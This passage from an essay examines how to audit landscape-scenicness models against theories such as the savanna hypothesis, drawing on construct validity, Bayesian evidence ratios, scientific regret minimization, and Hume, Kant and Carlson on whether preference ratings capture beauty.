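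Counting choices ignores how large each difference in score is. *DynaCF* (2026) records both how much a superficial change alters the gap between two answers' scores and whether it reverses their order. An auditor could do the same here, since a model that prefers the bare mountain by 0.01 points hardly has a preference. Gaps are harder to compare across reward models because their scales are arbitrary. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), one model's average bias was 26.975 on its own scale and another's was 0.002, but the first was not necessarily thousands of times more biased.

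### Whether the choices are independent

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the nine choices are independent given the hypothesis, but choices from a single model may not be. A typical scenicness model gives the same image the same score every time, so showing the image again adds no evidence. The 36 pairs from one set of nine images also contain much less information than 36 independent choices, because they all come from nine scores. If the model scores a bare mountain above a hill and the hill above a plain, it has to score the mountain above the plain.

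Even nine separate landscapes have things in common, such as the software that drew them. Suppose the model scores the bare mountain higher in all nine. If the choices are independent, the ratio is $1.75^9$, or about 154 to 1. If a single quirk determined them all, such as a tendency to give low scores to leaves drawn by that software, the nine choices provide only as much evidence as one, and the ratio is 1.75 to 1. The auditor could reduce this risk by varying the software, plants and lighting, and by retraining the model with different random seeds.

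Testing several models helps less when their answers are not independent. In the Deep Value Benchmark, pairs of models gave the same answer to 74% of questions on average. If each had independently followed the value 30% of the time, they would have agreed on about 58%. Landscape models that start from the same pre-trained network could also share quirks.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the context in which people deploy a general-purpose language model changes its preferences far more than rewording the question, reordering the options or changing the randomness of its answers. Asking the model the same question a hundred times may produce varied answers, as a survey would, and gives a precise estimate for that prompt. But those answers may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in another context, such as when it works as a planning assistant.

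### Rendered images and the question asked

Hägerhäll and colleagues used computer graphics for their controlled images partly because a photograph might show a place that was familiar or culturally important to one group. They cite several studies in which people judged such images much as they judged photographs, including one with people who had little experience of computer graphics. These findings may not apply to a neural network that has learned only from photographs. It might respond to the smooth grass or repeated trees in ways that are unrelated to how it scores real places.

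An image model could favour one kind of graphics. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a possibly similar effect in reward models, whose scores depend slightly on how typical an answer's wording is of a particular language model. This accounted for about 1% of the variation in rankings on average, but for 4% to 16% in individual reward models.

The auditor could check for this by rendering some real places from the ScenicOrNot collection and seeing whether the model ranks the renderings in the same order as the photographs. The auditor could instead edit photographs, using the double rewriting of Bharadwaj and colleagues. An image editor would remove the trees from a mountainside and then put similar trees back. Comparing the two edited pictures, rather than one of them with the original, would make it less likely that traces of editing caused the difference in score.

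The question people are asked matters as much as the picture they are shown. Hägerhäll and colleagues asked people where they would prefer to live, partly because earlier researchers had used that question to steer people away from judging only how a scene looked. A ScenicOrNot model predicts how scenic people find a picture, so the auditor can't use the choices of Hägerhäll's seven groups as the correct answers. The auditor would have to ask Europeans how scenic the nine images look.

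The difference also weakens the savanna hypothesis's prediction, because Orians's theory is about choosing a habitat. If an auditor decided that the theory implied nothing about scenic beauty, its probability for the bare mountain would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, and the ratio of 12.6 would fall to 3.8. A general-purpose model would allow a more direct test, since an auditor can ask it both questions about the same nine images. If people ranked the images differently for beauty than for where they would live, but the model gave the same ranking for both, the model would probably be using one overall impression for two different values.

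## What a match or mismatch with theory proves

The fourth premise is that a match with theory is evidence that a model has learned structure, and that a mismatch is evidence against the model. The problem behind it is that nobody can look up the true beauty of a moor to check a network's score. Psychologists met the same problem long before anyone trained a value model, because they could not observe anxiety directly to check that a questionnaire had measured it. For the premise to hold, the theory has to be fairly reliable about the target population, and it must not make the same mistakes as the model.

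### A network of expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed a way to check a measure when there is no better measure to compare it with. They used "construct" to mean an attribute that researchers assume people have, such as anxiety. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct. To judge this, researchers place the construct in a nomological network, a system of laws that link constructs to each other and to things people can observe. The network implies what the test scores should and shouldn't be related to.

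In one of their invented examples, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test may measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the students' thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two explanations, only anxiety fits the whole pattern, because a test of ambition should have shown some relation to career aims.

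For a scenicness model, the network might imply that scores rise with water, fall with car parks, and don't change with the weather in photos of the same view. An auditor can measure a failure of the weather prediction by rendering many places in randomly chosen weather. If the scores have a correlation of 0.40 with the brightness of the sky, then $0.40^2$, or 16%, of the variation in scores has nothing to do with the places.

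Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to varied predictions than to similar ones. Their example is a personality scale that psychologists built from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone later scored high on it, and so did professional actors. Clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted both results, and it is hard to think of another trait that would explain them. By the same reasoning, passing one test each on water, mystery and tree shape is stronger evidence for a landscape model than ranking thirty lakes above thirty car parks.

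A model can also match theory too closely. An intelligence-test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because some younger children should do better than some older ones. A landscape model would be suspect for the same reason if its ratings fit the savanna hypothesis better than people's ratings do.

### A validity argument for a scenicness model

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapted this tradition to machine learning. They argue that a score on a test dataset supports a broader conclusion only together with further assumptions:

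$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M$ is the measured score, $A$ the assumptions and $I$ the conclusion. Their procedure has four steps. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would follow, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

One of their examples is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer scientists long used to measure progress in image recognition. When another team collected new photographs in the same way, existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but the models' ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore doubt that a model's error rate on ImageNet predicts its error rate elsewhere, but accept that a model that ranks higher on ImageNet will usually rank higher elsewhere.

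An auditor could take the same four steps with the network that Seresinhe and colleagues trained, and might conclude that the network has learned how much British adults like the look of British landscapes. Getting from the test score to that conclusion takes three inferences, each with its own conditions.

| Inference | Conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the test photographs to others from the same source | The test photographs are numerous, typical of the source and unused in building the model | Good: about 43,000 held-out photographs. Models built later may have adapted to a dataset that researchers keep reusing |
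| From ScenicOrNot to other photographs and raters | The model does about as well when both change | Weak: two similar networks agreed only moderately with ScenicOrNot when they scored Flickr photographs, and nobody knows who the volunteers were |
| From predicted ratings to landscape preference | The question, the photographs and the measure of accuracy all suit the preference | Mixed: the photographs cover nearly all of Great Britain, but the usual measure of accuracy ignores disagreement between people |

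After the fourth step, the auditor can say that the network ranks photographs of British places roughly as ScenicOrNot's volunteers would, which is a much weaker claim than the original conclusion.

A theory audit mainly provides evidence for the inference from predicted ratings to landscape preference. If scores rise with mystery when nothing else in the picture changes, it's more plausible that the network responds to landscapes and not to habits of photography. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such inferences to the spans of a bridge, any one of which can fail while the others stand. So a match with Appleton's or the Kaplans' theory can't establish that anonymous website visitors resemble British adults.

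### Results that any model could produce

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, accept this logic but criticize the way well-being researchers apply it as "theory avoidant". Researchers check whether a questionnaire's scores correlate plausibly with income, health, friendship and so on, but almost everything that might matter to well-being correlates with almost everything else. Two questionnaires could therefore both pass even if money appears to matter more than relationships on one and less on the other.

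In well-being research, people's answers about how they judge their lives correlate more closely with material prosperity, while their answers about their moods correlate more closely with whether they have friends to count on and get to do what they do best. Some researchers prefer to ask about life as a whole because the answers are more sensitive to circumstances such as income. Alexandrova and Haybron reply that no correlation can settle whether well-being is sensitive to income, because that is part of what a theory of well-being has to determine.

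They also criticise a popular mood questionnaire whose designers cut down a long list of English mood words for statistical reasons. The designers kept "alert" and "attentive" but dropped joy and sadness, which nobody starting from a theory of happiness would have done. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, adds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test networks of relations, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

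The same complaint applies to landscape models. Imagine one model that scores moors above woods and another that scores woods above moors. Both score lakes high and car parks low, so both produce a list of sensible-looking results. An auditor needs a theory or a survey to decide how a good model of British taste would score moors and woods. A theory audit answers the charge of avoiding theory only if the auditor decides this before seeing the scores. Choosing whichever theory fits the scores afterwards would repeat the fault, as when Seresinhe's team read Appleton's theory into the weights of a regression they had already fitted.

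### How reliable the theory has to be

A small calculation shows how much a match can add. Suppose an auditor asks which of two landscapes the target population prefers. The theory gives the right answer with probability $t$ and the model with probability $m$, and their errors are independent. A match means that both are right or both are wrong, so

$$P(\text{model right} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{tm}{tm + (1-t)(1-m)}.$$

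A mismatch means that exactly one of them is wrong, so

$$P(\text{model wrong} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{t(1-m)}{t(1-m) + (1-t)m}.$$

The table gives the results for a model that the auditor initially expects to be right 70% of the time.

| Reliability of the theory ($t$) | Model right, given a match | Model wrong, given a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 98% |

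If a theory predicts people's preferences no better than a coin toss, an auditor learns nothing from whether a model agrees with it. The theory that people prefer half-open land may be close to this for the British public, because it did badly outside Sweden and has hardly been tested in Britain. At the other extreme, hardly anyone disputes principles such as taking the gamble with the better chance of every prize, so Thomas and colleagues could use that one to find noise in a dataset.

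Getting one comparison right does not show that a model has learned the underlying structure, since a model that merely adds points for blue will also rank a lake above a car park. The auditor therefore also needs comparisons that a model relying on such an artifact would get wrong.

### Theory on both sides of the comparison

A theory and a model may agree because one of them shaped the other. A match is then weaker evidence that the model is right, because the two may share errors, whereas the calculation above assumed that their errors were independent. Suppose that $t$ is 80%, $m$ is 70%, and the model is wrong wherever the theory is wrong. They are then both right in 70% of comparisons and both wrong in 20%, so when they match, the probability that the model is right is 70/90, or 78%, compared with 90% for independent errors.

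A model can match a theory because people who have studied the theory are common among its raters. In the experiment by Hägerhäll and colleagues, the only group that significantly preferred half-open land had studied the theories that predict this preference. The team also cites a 2000 study by Herzog and colleagues in which landscape architecture students liked open scenes more than other students did. Suppose ordinary raters give half-open land and dense woodland 6 each, while trained raters give them 8 and 5. If trained raters supply a fifth of the ratings, the averages are 6.4 and 5.8. A model trained on them will appear to confirm the theory, although four-fifths of the ratings show no preference.

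The theorist may also have chosen the test pictures. *Beautimeter* (Jiang, 2025) describes a tool based on the work of the architect Christopher Alexander, who held that beautiful things share 15 properties, such as strong centres and thick boundaries. The tool asks GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to score two pictures from 0 to 1 on each property and to report which is more beautiful. Jiang tested it on 46 pairs of pictures from Alexander's own book, treating Alexander's opinion of each pair as the correct answer.

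Alexander's ideas supplied the checklist, the pictures and the answers. The prompt names him, and GPT-4o's training text probably included his ideas. Agreement with those answers could show that GPT-4o can apply Alexander's theory, which would be useful to someone who needed ratings of strong centres, but not that people find the chosen pictures more beautiful. Jiang writes that the tool outperforms average human judgement "by far", which makes sense only if Alexander is right where other people disagree with him.

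Some independent evidence supports Alexander. In 1992, 89 of 110 architecture students at Berkeley thought that a house in a Bangkok slum had more "life" than a postmodern tower, and none chose the tower. But Alexander had picked both buildings, and he asked about life rather than beauty. A fairer test would use pictures chosen by someone who had never heard of the 15 properties and compare the tool's choices with those of ordinary people.

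General-purpose models are especially prone to this problem because they are trained on so much text. Lin (2027) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs* that questions from standard personality tests appear word for word on the internet, so a language model may answer them from memory. Its training text probably also includes discussions of Appleton and Orians, so it could score a picture of scattered trees highly because the picture matches a textbook description of savanna. ScenicOrNot networks trained only on photographs and ratings can't have learned the theory from text, although their raters might have read about it.

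Some circularity is harmless, and a field may need it to get started. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. Thermometers later proved better than touch, since different observers got the same readings and samples of one material melted at nearly the same temperature each time. That regularity did not come from the sense of touch, so it was independent evidence for the thermometer.

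To audit a model against a landscape theory, the auditor would need a comparable result from people who have never studied landscape. Appleton's theory, for example, predicts that a view will become more attractive when the observer moves from behind a hedge to above it. These people could judge pictures of the two views, and the auditor could compare the model's judgements with theirs. If the model favours the open view much more strongly than they do, the extra preference probably came from somewhere other than the public.

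### Theories that stretch

An auditor can't check a model against a theory that can accommodate any result. Biophilia, the supposed inborn attraction to living things, is a good test case. Hand and colleagues found that children preferred gardens and other managed green spaces to places with more species, even when they had access to both. The researchers concluded that this did not fit the biophilia hypothesis.

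NAAEE's *Children's preferences for less diverse greenspaces do not disprove biophilia* summarises a 2017 reply by Fattorini and colleagues to Hand's study of children aged 9 to 11. Fattorini's team argues that children of that age may have already absorbed the taste for neat lawns common among city dwellers, and that this could have altered an inborn preference for wilder places. In their view, Hand's study did not really test the biophilia hypothesis.

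The reply is right that experience can override an inborn preference by the age of ten. But experience could also explain results that seem to favour inborn preferences. Balling and Falk took the liking of 8- and 11-year-olds for savanna as a sign of an innate preference, but if culture can turn a ten-year-old against wild places, it can also teach an eleven-year-old to like parkland. Researchers should make the same assumption about culture's influence on children of this age whether or not the result supports their theory.

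Fattorini's explanation can be tested if we add a prediction about which children should differ. If city culture suppresses an attraction to wild nature, the attraction should be stronger in younger children and in children who have seen fewer lawns. Meidenbauer's experiment gives some evidence against this, since the youngest children had the strongest preference for urban scenes, but it did not compare gardens with wilder places. Without such a prediction, biophilia should not be used to audit a model trained on adults, because a model that rated wild land low would fit it as well as one that rated it high.

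*Pleistocene Hypothesis* (2022) extends the savanna hypothesis to Europe. It concedes that evidence for a preference for savanna-like land is "only partial", citing, for instance, a study in which students liked beaches and lakes best and marshes and swamps least, whether or not the landscapes were familiar. It proposes that an African preference for park-like land got a "refreshment" when modern humans reached Ice Age Europe. During warm periods, elephants, rhinoceroses and giant deer may have grazed forests into open woodland. During cold periods, mammoths and musk oxen lived on steppe and tundra with patches of trees.

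The evidence for this extension is independent of landscape ratings, since researchers reconstructed the vegetation from sources such as ancient pollen. The extension also changes which results would count against the theory. Han's American students rated tundra among the most beautiful biomes, which fits poorly with a theory about African grassland but better with one in which people also lived beside European tundra for thousands of years. The paper adds that experience and learning can suppress a person's first emotional response to a scene.

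The more outcomes a theory allows, the less informative a match with it becomes. Suppose an artifact is equally likely to make any of Hägerhäll's three levels of vegetation a model's favourite. If the savanna hypothesis firmly predicts medium vegetation, a medium favourite supports the hypothesis over the artifact by $1/(1/3)$, or 3 to 1. If the hypothesis also allows sparse vegetation, as on steppe, with no reason to expect one level over the other, each has a probability of 1/2 under the hypothesis and the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1. If it also allows that learning replaced the preference with a taste for dense woods, and all three levels are equally likely under it, the ratio falls to 1 to 1.

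Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise a theory after a failed prediction, but require them to test the revision on fresh data. Otherwise researchers could tailor the theory to the first sample. A revised theory might predict that people with Ice Age European ancestors like open land more than others do. The contrast between Hägerhäll's Swedish students and her five tropical groups would fit, but it isn't fresh data, because she published it four years before the Pleistocene hypothesis, which cites it. Schooling, climate and other factors could also explain the contrast. An auditor should therefore state which version of a theory is being tested and which results would count against it, and treat any later version as a new theory.

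### Theory, probe or model

If a model scores dense woodland above scattered trees, contrary to the savanna hypothesis, the model may be wrong about people's preferences. The theory may also be wrong about them, at least in the target population. Or the probe, meaning the auditor's pictures and procedure, may be faulty, perhaps because the software drew scattered trees as identical green lumps. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same three possibilities for psychological tests, and write that after a failed prediction "any link in the chain may be wrong".

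Faulty probes have already misled researchers who study language models. Lin describes how GPT models seemed to have humanlike moral preferences, such as saving more lives and putting people before animals. When Oh and Demberg relabeled the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. Any conclusion about the models' values, or about a moral theory that fitted them, would have depended on the labels. Lin uses the term "measurement phantoms" for statistical patterns that researchers mistake for real psychological traits.

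The probe is usually the easiest of the three to check, so an auditor should start there by mirroring the pictures, redrawing the trees with other software or swapping the order of the options. If the mismatch remains, the auditor should next show the same pictures to people from the target population. The table gives the most likely interpretation when the savanna hypothesis predicts scattered trees.

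| Model prefers | People prefer | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Dense woodland | Dense woodland | The theory is wrong for this population |
| Dense woodland | Scattered trees | The model is wrong |
| Scattered trees | Dense woodland | Both are wrong, possibly because trained raters or the theorist's own pictures influenced the model |
| Scattered trees | Scattered trees | No fault is visible |

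In the third row the model matches the theory and is still wrong, which the auditor would have missed without asking people.

Theory is useful even if the auditor has to ask people anyway, because a survey covers only the pictures in it and the model will score millions of others. A theory can indicate which few comparisons are worth putting to people. If their answers confirm the theory, the auditor has some reason to expect the same response to similar places. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends evaluating theories separately from validating tests. For an audit, this would mean testing whether British people prefer half-open landscapes before using that prediction to judge a model of their preferences.

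Someone who wants to use a model may have to decide whether to rely on it before researchers have found the cause of a mismatch. In such cases, Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test. A developer may bet that the theory is wrong and continue the research, but a planning agency should not base final decisions on the model until someone has explained the mismatch.

### When a model corrects a theory

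Sometimes the theory needs revising, and a model can show where. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) tested this idea on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a runaway car should kill. The paper used about 15 million decisions in which the car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

Their theory gives each group a value,

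$$v = \sum_i u_i l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m,$$

where $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ (such as girls, doctors or dogs) and $u_i$ is the worth of each. The second sum adds moral principles. If principle $m$ applies to the group, $f_m$ is 1 and the value changes by $\lambda_m$. The first version had two principles, a penalty if saving the group required the car to swerve and a penalty if the group was crossing illegally. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two groups' values into a probability that people save one or the other. This theory, with 22 adjustable numbers, predicted 75.6% of held-out decisions correctly. A neural network with more than 3,000 predicted 76.8%.

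The obvious way to improve the theory is to study its largest errors. But if $y$ is an observed result, $f$ the true tendency behind it and $g$ the theory's prediction, the expected squared error is

$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. In a large dataset, the biggest errors are often just the noisiest results. In the biggest one here, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. The theory had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, the figure was between 11.3% and 25.5%, so the theory and the network were almost certainly right and the recorded result was wrong.

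Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the theory with the network rather than with the raw data. They call this scientific regret minimization, because it concentrates on errors that the theory could have avoided. The largest disagreements involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In one, the theory predicted that 70% of participants would choose a particular option, the network predicted 27%, and 30% chose it. The researchers concluded that people follow a separate principle of saving humans before animals, and added it to the theory. After four rounds of additions, the theory also predicted 76.8% of decisions correctly, and a person could still read every weight in it.

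The comparison also suggested three subtler effects, which the team tested in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants. In choices between a person and a dog, participants saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. Participants also seemed more forgiving of children who crossed illegally alone than of children who did so with an adult, though one of the four predicted differences was not significant. At crossings without a signal, when the car was heading for someone whom participants valued less, such as a man rather than a woman, they treated that person almost like an illegal pedestrian. All four predicted differences appeared.

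These experiments provide the fresh data that Cronbach and Meehl call for and are the best reason to believe the new principles. The comparison with the network would not have been enough, because a network smooths out irregular noise but learns artifacts, which are regular. If someone had used this method on the online gambling choices that Thomas and colleagues studied, the revised theory might have gained a principle that people like worse gambles. The method also can't detect a mistake that the network shares with the theory, since the two then agree.

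Agrawal and colleagues had people interpret each disagreement partly to keep out patterns peculiar to the dataset, citing networks for medical images that had learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Even so, the six broad contrasts they added first, such as human against animal and young against old, were the ones the Moral Machine's designers had used to construct dilemmas. The new experiments also used Moral Machine scenes, so they show that other people respond to these scenes in the same way, but not that the principles apply to other moral choices.

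Automating the process removes that human check. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) used Centaur, a model trained on many psychology experiments, to find gaps in simple formulas for how people choose between two products on the advice of four experts. A language model then rewrote the formulas. Lower scores were better, and extra parameters raised a formula's score. After five rounds, the average score was 80.7, close to Centaur's 72.5, and the best formula reached 71.7. That formula gives extra weight to the most reliable expert.

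The result is impressive because nobody told the language model what to look for. But the best of 30 runs will look good partly by luck, and the team apparently scored the formulas on the same people whose choices had guided the revisions. The idea may also have been in the language model's training data, since psychologists published a similar compromise between following one expert and weighing all four in 2018. If Centaur had learned an artifact, nothing in the procedure would have kept that artifact out of the theory.

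A landscape model should be used to correct a theory only if it predicts ratings better than the theory does, including ratings by people and of photographs outside its training data. The disagreement should also persist when the probe changes, and a new experiment with the target population should confirm it. At most, ScenicOrNot's networks have predicted ratings better than the theory does; they have not met the other conditions. The method could still help with these networks because the average ratings of single photographs are so noisy. If votes on a photograph have a standard deviation of 2, the average of seven votes has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{7}$, or about 0.76 points. A theorist who studied the largest errors one by one would therefore often be explaining chance.

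An auditor who revises a theory to fit a model can't then use that theory to audit the same model, because the revised predictions will match it by design. The auditor would need a different model trained on different ratings, or predictions that the revision did not change.

### Rival theories against an artifact

Rival theories can jointly count against an artifact even if no one knows which of them is right. If the model has learned structure, the probability of a result $R$ is a weighted average of its probabilities under the theories,

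$$P(R \mid \text{structure}) = \sum_k w_k\, P(R \mid T_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the auditor's confidence in theory $T_k$ and the weights add up to 1. An average can't be higher than its highest component or lower than its lowest. The auditor can therefore set limits on the evidence without choosing the weights.

The hypothetical model that learned the look of the Scottish Highlands might score wooded mountains well above wooded plains. Let the probability of this result be, with invented numbers, 0.3 under the savanna hypothesis, 0.2 under familiarity, 0.7 under the expert rule and 0.1 under the artifact. The result then favours structure over the artifact by at least 0.2/0.1, or 2 to 1, whichever theory is right. If mountains instead scored higher only when bare, and this had a probability of at most 0.1 under every theory and 0.6 under the artifact, the result would favour the artifact by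 at least 6 to 1.

The best images for ruling out an artifact are those on which the rival theories agree and the artifact would produce a different result, rather than those that separate the theories.

Disagreement between theories can hide an artifact if the auditor counts any match as a success. If one theory predicts that people like medium vegetation best, another sparse and a third dense, every possible favourite matches some theory. Averaging the theories' probabilities for a result prevents this, because the average is high only for results that are likely under the more credible theories.

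The limits hold only for the theories on the list. In the hypothetical audit, a preference for open views also explained why trees cancelled the advantage of mountains. If the result has a probability of 0.6 under that explanation, the same as under the artifact, the guaranteed 6 to 1 in favour of the artifact falls to 1 to 1. The auditor would then have to test that explanation separately before blaming the model.

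## From what people prefer to what is valuable

Suppose an auditor has ruled out every known artifact and confirmed that a scenicness model predicts what British people like to look at. According to the fifth premise, the model has then captured the value at issue, beauty. Marsh (2025), a landscape ecologist, rejects this step in *The challenges of natural beauty measurement*, arguing that people's ratings of landscape beauty show which combinations of qualities they prefer but reveal little about beauty itself. Marsh's examples include research based on ScenicOrNot.

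Part of the complaint is that people usually rate framed photographs indoors, quickly and by sight alone, whereas someone walking through a valley also hears it and watches the light change. Researchers could improve the survey by taking people outdoors, but they would still record only what people liked, and people can like something that doesn't deserve it.

### Three targets for a model

A model of landscape beauty could estimate liking, reflective endorsement or merit. Liking is how people respond to a landscape now. Reflective endorsement is the response they would stand by after looking longer, learning about the place and comparing it with others. Merit is how far the landscape deserves appreciation, whatever people feel about it.

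All three probably agree about a sunlit lake below a mountain, but they can differ about a wetland. Suppose volunteers give an average of 3 out of 10 to a photograph of a flat fen in November, with brown sedge, standing water and a grey sky. A model that predicts 3 is right about how much the volunteers like the scene.

The philosopher Holmes Rolston (2000), in *Aesthetics in the Swamps*, argues that swamps deserve much more appreciation than they usually get. He grants that they offer little as scenery and that most people think of them as slimy and dismal. But wetlands can be among the most productive habitats on Earth. Peat in many Finnish mires holds a record of some 8,000 years of plant life, and sundews survive on the poor soil by trapping insects. In Rolston's view, people who understand these things can find beauty in how life persists there.

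In *Measuring the beauty of forests*, Maloof (2010) tested whether learning what forests do changes how beautiful people find them. Maloof had 334 students stand in two Maryland pine plantations, one 11 years old and the other 57, and mark each forest's beauty on a line from 0 (unattractive) to 20 (beautiful). One randomly chosen group had just heard a 20-minute talk on functions such as storing carbon and improving water quality. These students gave the young forest an average of 9.2 and the mature one 12.3, compared with 8.4 and 11.9 from students who had not heard the talk. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

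Maloof's experiment is too limited to support its conclusions that knowledge does not appreciably alter the perception of beauty and that this strengthens the case for a biological basis. Judging by the published standard errors, a true gain of nearly 2 points for the young forest would still fit the data, and the two forests were only 3.3 points apart. A twenty-minute talk on carbon and stormwater is also far less than the education Rolston has in mind. And a taste learned over a whole childhood would probably survive such a short talk as easily as an inherited one.

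Knowledge can also lower a rating. Scarbrough's *What Makes Nature Beautiful?* quotes Mark Twain on learning to pilot a steamboat. Once Twain could read the Mississippi for wind, rising water and hidden reefs, "the romance and the beauty were all gone". Visitors might like the fen more after learning about its orchids, or less after learning about malaria. Before a developer can model reflective endorsement, someone has to specify what people would learn and for how long, and that choice may determine the answer.

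Mistaking a model of what people like for a model of what is valuable could do damage. *Riparian vegetation restoration*, a study of restored rivers, notes that attractive landscapes tend to get better protection regardless of their ecological value, and Rolston writes that the world has lost half its wetlands since 1900. An agency that made this mistake would have one more reason to drain a wetland that people find unattractive.

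### Hume's qualified judges

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held in *Of the Standard of Taste* that beauty is a feeling in people, not a quality of objects. But he also held that some people's feelings are better guides than others'. He thought it as absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton as to claim that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

Hume's explanation is that certain qualities of objects naturally please people whose faculties are sound, but many people fail to notice them. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied, revealing an old key on a leather thong. A good critic similarly notices what others miss. Hume's ideal critics have good sense, delicate feeling, practice, experience in making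 comparisons, and freedom from prejudice, and he takes their joint verdict as the standard of taste.

ScenicOrNot's volunteers fall well short of this. Hume warned that a "flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies a first look, and that showy beauties please at once but soon lose their appeal. He also thought that a mixture of faint flavours tests a palate better than strong ones do. By that reasoning, ranking lakes above car parks is no evidence that a model has delicacy of taste. The fen, with its small flowers and muted colours, would be a better test.

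The difficulty is identifying the judges. Hume called this a question of fact and relied partly on the test of time, which Homer had passed. Opinions of landscapes have been less steady, as the change in European attitudes to mountains shows. Hume's essay illustrates how hard it is to be free of prejudice. He assumes that "a peasant or Indian" would greatly admire the coarsest painting, and doesn't consider that such people might be practised judges of things he had never learned to see. A panel chosen by Hume's criteria could share the taste of whoever chose it.

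### Kant's demand for agreement

Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement*, distinguished the beautiful from the merely agreeable. He thought someone who enjoys wine from the Canary Islands should be content to say that it is agreeable "to me". But he thought it ridiculous to say that a building is beautiful "for me", because to call it beautiful is to demand that everyone take pleasure in it. People make this demand even when they expect others to disagree. Kant thought the demand could be legitimate because the pleasure comes from the free play of imagination and understanding, faculties that all people share, rather than from a private desire.

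A volunteer who gives a beach 9 because it would be nice to swim there has reported that it is agreeable, in Kant's sense, and ScenicOrNot's data can't separate that vote from a judgement of beauty. For Kant, even a survey without such votes would prove nothing about beauty, because "a collection of votes" can't make a judgement of taste valid. If a hundred people praise a poem, a reader may doubt his own taste, but he can't properly call the poem beautiful until he feels the pleasure himself. If a play followed all the critics' rules and still displeased Kant, he would rather suppose that the rules were wrong than let them decide his judgement.

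Maloof, by contrast, takes agreement as support for a shared, objective basis for beauty. Among students who preferred one forest to the other, 83% chose the mature one (about 71% of everyone who answered). Kant could accept this result as evidence of a common taste and still deny that any percentage establishes beauty. But his position provides no public way to find out who is mistaken. He admits that people often mistake a private liking for a judgement of taste, but on his account they can check only by looking into their own minds.

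### Natural science as a guide

*Appreciation and the Natural Environment* (Carlson, 1979) proposed a more public standard, modelled on the appreciation of art. Scarbrough explains that people need to know what kind of artwork they are looking at. A painting may need only one viewpoint, for example, whereas a sculpture rewards walking around it. For nature, Carlson holds that the relevant knowledge comes from science, and that it is a mistake to treat a landscape as a picture. Eighteenth-century tourists did this literally when they viewed scenery with a Claude glass, which framed it like a painting. ScenicOrNot's volunteers have to treat landscapes as pictures, because the site gives them only a picture to judge.

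On this view, someone who finds the fen dull may be looking for the wrong things. Two photographs that look the same could also deserve different scores. A lake's vivid colour might come from minerals or from pollution, and a model that received only pixels could not distinguish the two.

Scarbrough describes several objections. Noël Carroll asked which scientific category anyone needs to appreciate a waterfall. If "waterfall" is enough, common sense will do. Emily Brady argued that science may enrich appreciation but isn't essential to it, and that ecological value is distinct from aesthetic value even where they overlap. This distinction matters especially for the fen, whose productivity may be a reason to protect it but not to call it beautiful. Similarly, for Kant, judging that something is good depends on a concept of the thing, while judging that it is beautiful does not.

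Rolston could reply that knowledge changes what people perceive. Someone who has never heard of sundews sees a sparkle on wet ground, while a botanist sees an insect trap. This is a good reply when the viewer is kneeling in the fen, but a weaker defence of a high score for a wide photograph in which nobody can see the sundews.

### Disagreement without fault

Perhaps neither the person who loves the fen nor the person who finds it dull is mistaken. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement. Hume sets out an extreme version before arguing against it: a thousand people can have different feelings about the same object and all be right, because a feeling does not represent anything in the object. He accepts a limited version himself, calling differences in taste between good critics "blameless" when they come from temperament or from the customs of their age and country. He thinks a reader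 may well prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

The idea has trouble explaining disagreement. If one person says the fen is beautiful and another denies it, they seem to contradict each other, so one of them should be wrong. A defender could reply that each is only reporting a feeling, but then they disagree no more than two people who report different shoe sizes. The defender could instead say that each claim is true relative to the speaker's own standard of taste. Both people can then be right, but the defender has to give up Kant's point that a person who calls something beautiful claims to speak for everyone.

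The table applies these views to a model that gives the fen 3, the same as the volunteers' average.

| View | When the score of 3 is an error | Whether expert rules could correct the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | When qualified judges would jointly give a different score | Yes, if the rules reflect what pleases such judges |
| Kant | The score can be wrong about what people like, but no survey or rule can prove it wrong about beauty | No |
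| Carlson | When it reflects how the fen looks as a picture and ignores what kind of place it is | Yes, if the rules draw on natural science |
| Faultless disagreement | Only when it misstates the taste of the people it is meant to represent | No, since the experts only add another taste |

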